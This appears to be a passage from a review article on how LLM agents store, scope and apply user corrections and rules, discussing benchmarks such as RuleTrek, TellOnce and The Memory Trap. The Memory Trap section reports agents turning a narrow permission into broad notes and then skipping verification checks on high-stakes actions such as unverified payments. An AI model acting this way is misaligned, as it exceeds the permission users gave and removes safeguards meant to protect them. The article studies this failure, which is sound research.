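These are six of the 11 models tested. The scores run from 0 to 100 but aren't simple percentages of correct answers. In the last two columns, a wrong answer scores zero and a right one loses points for weak reasoning. The first column uses a different scale, so GPT-6.1 Sol's scores of 62.5 and 60.4 don't mean that it was about equally good at both skills.

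Giving GPT-6.1 Sol the right rules raised its score by only five points, even though Yuan and colleagues attributed 54.9% of its failures to choosing the wrong rules. The gain was probably small because the model also had trouble applying the rules in many of those tasks. This wouldn't show in the classification, which recorded only the earliest decisive error in each failure. The average score for the full task also fell as the chains of rules grew longer, from 62.3 for chains of at most one link to 26.4 for chains of five or more.

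One task uses the rules of a fantasy game. A protective spell saves a patient the first time an injury would reduce them to zero health, and then ends. Qwen3.8-Flash found this rule but treated the spell as still active after its first use, so it concluded that the patient hadn't died and that a later attempt at revival had no effect. GPT-6.1 Sol ended the protection after the first use and got the whole sequence right. The spell is a scoped exception that lapses without any new instruction, as the August ban on sales reports should.

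In a tax task, Qwen3.8-Flash wrongly calculated a tax of $16,564 because it never found the rule for combining short-term losses with long-term gains. It got the correct figure of $15,644 when it received the rules, although it had failed another task despite having the relevant rule.

RuleTrek covers exceptions and precedence, but its documents don't change during a task. The grader can use the version and conditions an agent reports to identify a rule, but it doesn't score them separately, so the scores can't show how often an agent picks an outdated version of the right rule.

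### "This time" and "from now on"

When a user corrects an agent, the memory system has to decide how long the correction should last. If someone who likes concise answers says "be detailed this time", the stored preference should stay as it is. "From now on, be more detailed" should change it. TellOnce, the system that Zhou and colleagues built, makes this decision before it stores anything:

1. A language model checks whether the user's message might contain a correction worth keeping.
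2. It reads the recent conversation to work out what the user rejected, what remains acceptable and what should change.
3. It compares the result with the user's exact words and the rules already in the library.
4. It then reuses, revises, replaces or adds a rule. If the meaning or scope remains unclear, it stores nothing.

In TellOnce, "in this project, do not add new dependencies" creates a lasting rule for that project, but "for this refactor only, add no dependencies" does not. An exception stays attached to the rule it modifies. TellOnce removes a rule only when the user explicitly retracts it, and the current instruction always takes priority over the library of stored rules.

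Zhou and colleagues tested the sorting step on 192 instructions. It rejected all 48 that applied only to the current task and accepted 113 of the 120 that should last. It stored none of the other 24, which didn't make clear when the rule should take effect. Gemma 4 31B got the whole decision right, including scope and trigger, in 175 cases, GPT-5.6 Luna in 173 and Claude Haiku 4.5 in 160.

The update test for TellOnce used 16 real corrections from three users. TellOnce chose the right kind of change in 15 cases, and in 13 it also picked the right rule to change. Most errors involved several similar rules, any of which the user might have meant. The sample is very small, and its categories don't include exceptions that lapse on a date, such as "No sales reports in August", which is neither limited to one task nor permanent.

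Two other designs change instructions while an agent is working. *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?* (2026) describes PM-Bench, in which an agent must remember to do 83 things over a simulated week. Eleven later messages reschedule six of them, change the cue for three and cancel two. *Towards Robust Long-Lived Agents* (2026) schedules 26 changes across 18 environments. In the carbon credits environment, two policies change while an earlier allocation rule stays in force, so an agent that discarded all its old rules would lose one it still needs.

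### When permission for a chore becomes a general rule

Permission to skip a confirmation is a limited exception to the usual practice of asking first. In *The Memory Trap*, Liang, Fernández Fisac and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents apply such permission only where it was meant to apply. The agents did 20 minor coding chores, such as deleting an old to-do file. When an agent asked for confirmation, the user replied with something like "you don't need to keep asking me", and the agent wrote a note for later sessions.

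In new sessions, the agents faced simulated tasks with much higher stakes, such as a payment to an account that nobody had verified. Without memory, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.7 skipped the necessary check in less than 1% of episodes. With their own notes, Sonnet 4.6 skipped it in 66% to 81% of episodes, depending on the task set, and Opus 4.7 skipped it in 35% to 58%. The permission came only from coding chores, but the effect was about as large in everyday tasks.

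Much of the damage occurred when the agents wrote the notes. Sonnet 4.6 wrote in one note that the user "does not want to be asked for confirmation before taking actions". A model judge rated 93% of 599 notes as broader than what the user had said, the same mistake as writing that Tom handles every invoice when he handles only those over 5,000 euros.

Better notes wouldn't solve the whole problem. Liang and colleagues also gave the agents the raw transcript of the chore, which records exactly what the user said and when. The two models still skipped the check in 10% to 60% of episodes. Let $S_H$ be the situations that the user's permission covers and $S_m$ those that the memory covers. For an unwarranted action in situation $x$, where $x \notin S_H$, there are two cases:

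$$x \in S_m \;\text{(the memory is too broad)}, \qquad x \notin S_m \;\text{(the agent stretches the memory)}.$$

A transcript has $S_m = S_H$, so every such action after reading one belongs to the second case, where the agent had the right information but applied it too widely.

"You don't need to keep asking me" is vague, and some users would mean it as a general rule. But half of the test sets involved checks that the agent could run without asking anyone. The user had never waived those checks, but Sonnet 4.6 still skipped them in 66% of the coding tasks. TellOnce's policy of storing nothing when the scope is unclear might prevent some overbroad notes, but it wouldn't stop an agent from applying a narrow note too broadly.

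### What TellOnce changed in later work

Zhou and colleagues tested the full system by having three simulated users correct agents during a set of learning tasks. They then froze the stored rules and gave the agents new tasks without further corrections. The tasks came from ClawArena, where agents work with files that change during a scenario, and from the travel-planning part of MemoryArena. PGMem, a graph-based memory system, was the strongest competitor. The table shows the percentage of questions on which the agent violated at least one applicable preference.

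| Model and test | No memory (%) | Mem0 (%) | PGMem (%) | TellOnce's rules as plain text (%) | Full TellOnce (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna, ClawArena | 99.8 | 83.1 | 73.6 | 54.6 | 34.7 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, ClawArena | 100.0 | 93.0 | 81.5 | 58.7 | 39.2 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, ClawArena | 98.8 | 96.1 | 88.1 | 86.3 | 68.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, MemoryArena | 56.5 | 53.6 | 36.5 | 16.8 | 13.6 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, MemoryArena | 56.2 | 47.5 | 15.6 | 16.9 | 12.6 |
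| Claude Haiku 4.5, MemoryArena | 37.8 | 33.8 | 32.7 | 18.2 | 14.5 |

TellOnce had the lowest rate in every row, and agents using it completed their tasks about as well as with the other systems. The full version selects the relevant rules, checks the agent's work against them and asks for revisions. But in five of the six rows, just giving the agent TellOnce's rules as text produced most of the improvement over Mem0. Storing a correction as a clear rule with its scope seems to matter more than the checks, although the checks helped a lot on ClawArena.

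One model, GPT-6 Luna, simulated the users, ran TellOnce's semantic checks and graded the results. The grader wasn't given the outcomes of the checks, but work that has passed a check by GPT-6 Luna probably has an advantage when the same model grades it. This could inflate the last column, but it affects the plain-text column less because those agents got no checks.

The simulated users' preferences also stayed the same throughout, so the table shows how well corrections carry over to new work. The evidence on updating a stored rule still comes mainly from the 16 separate cases.

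### How far simulated work resembles real use

Zhou and colleagues compared their simulated users with five real researchers at 790 points in real conversations. The simulation was good at predicting whether a researcher would correct the agent, with an F1 of 0.91, but when a researcher did, the simulation identified the underlying preference only 67% of the time. Simulated corrections may therefore come at realistic moments but ask for different things than people would. The diagnostic with 29 checks used real corrections, but they all came from one person, and the team behind it chose problems that kept recurring, so its 45% violation rate with all the rules supplied isn't an estimate for coding agents in general.

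Nakayashiki wrote the outdated warning into the scenario and made the outcome depend on correcting it. The experiment shows what happens when a warning is outdated and checks are limited, but not how often this occurs. In most companies, many old warnings presumably still hold, and checking each one would waste time.

Liang and colleagues loaded the agent's note into every new session. A system that retrieves memories by similarity might not return a note about deleting files when the task is a payment. The tasks stayed the same when the memory was added, so within the experiment the memory caused the rise from under 1% to as much as 81%. The rates in a real product could be very different.

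Real assistants also work inside other software, and Lyu and colleagues recommend that production systems check identity and permissions in the tools themselves rather than rely on the model. A payment system that requires a second person's approval can block a transfer regardless of what is in the agent's notes. But that requirement won't stop the agent from leaving debug files behind or refusing a discount that the company has since approved.
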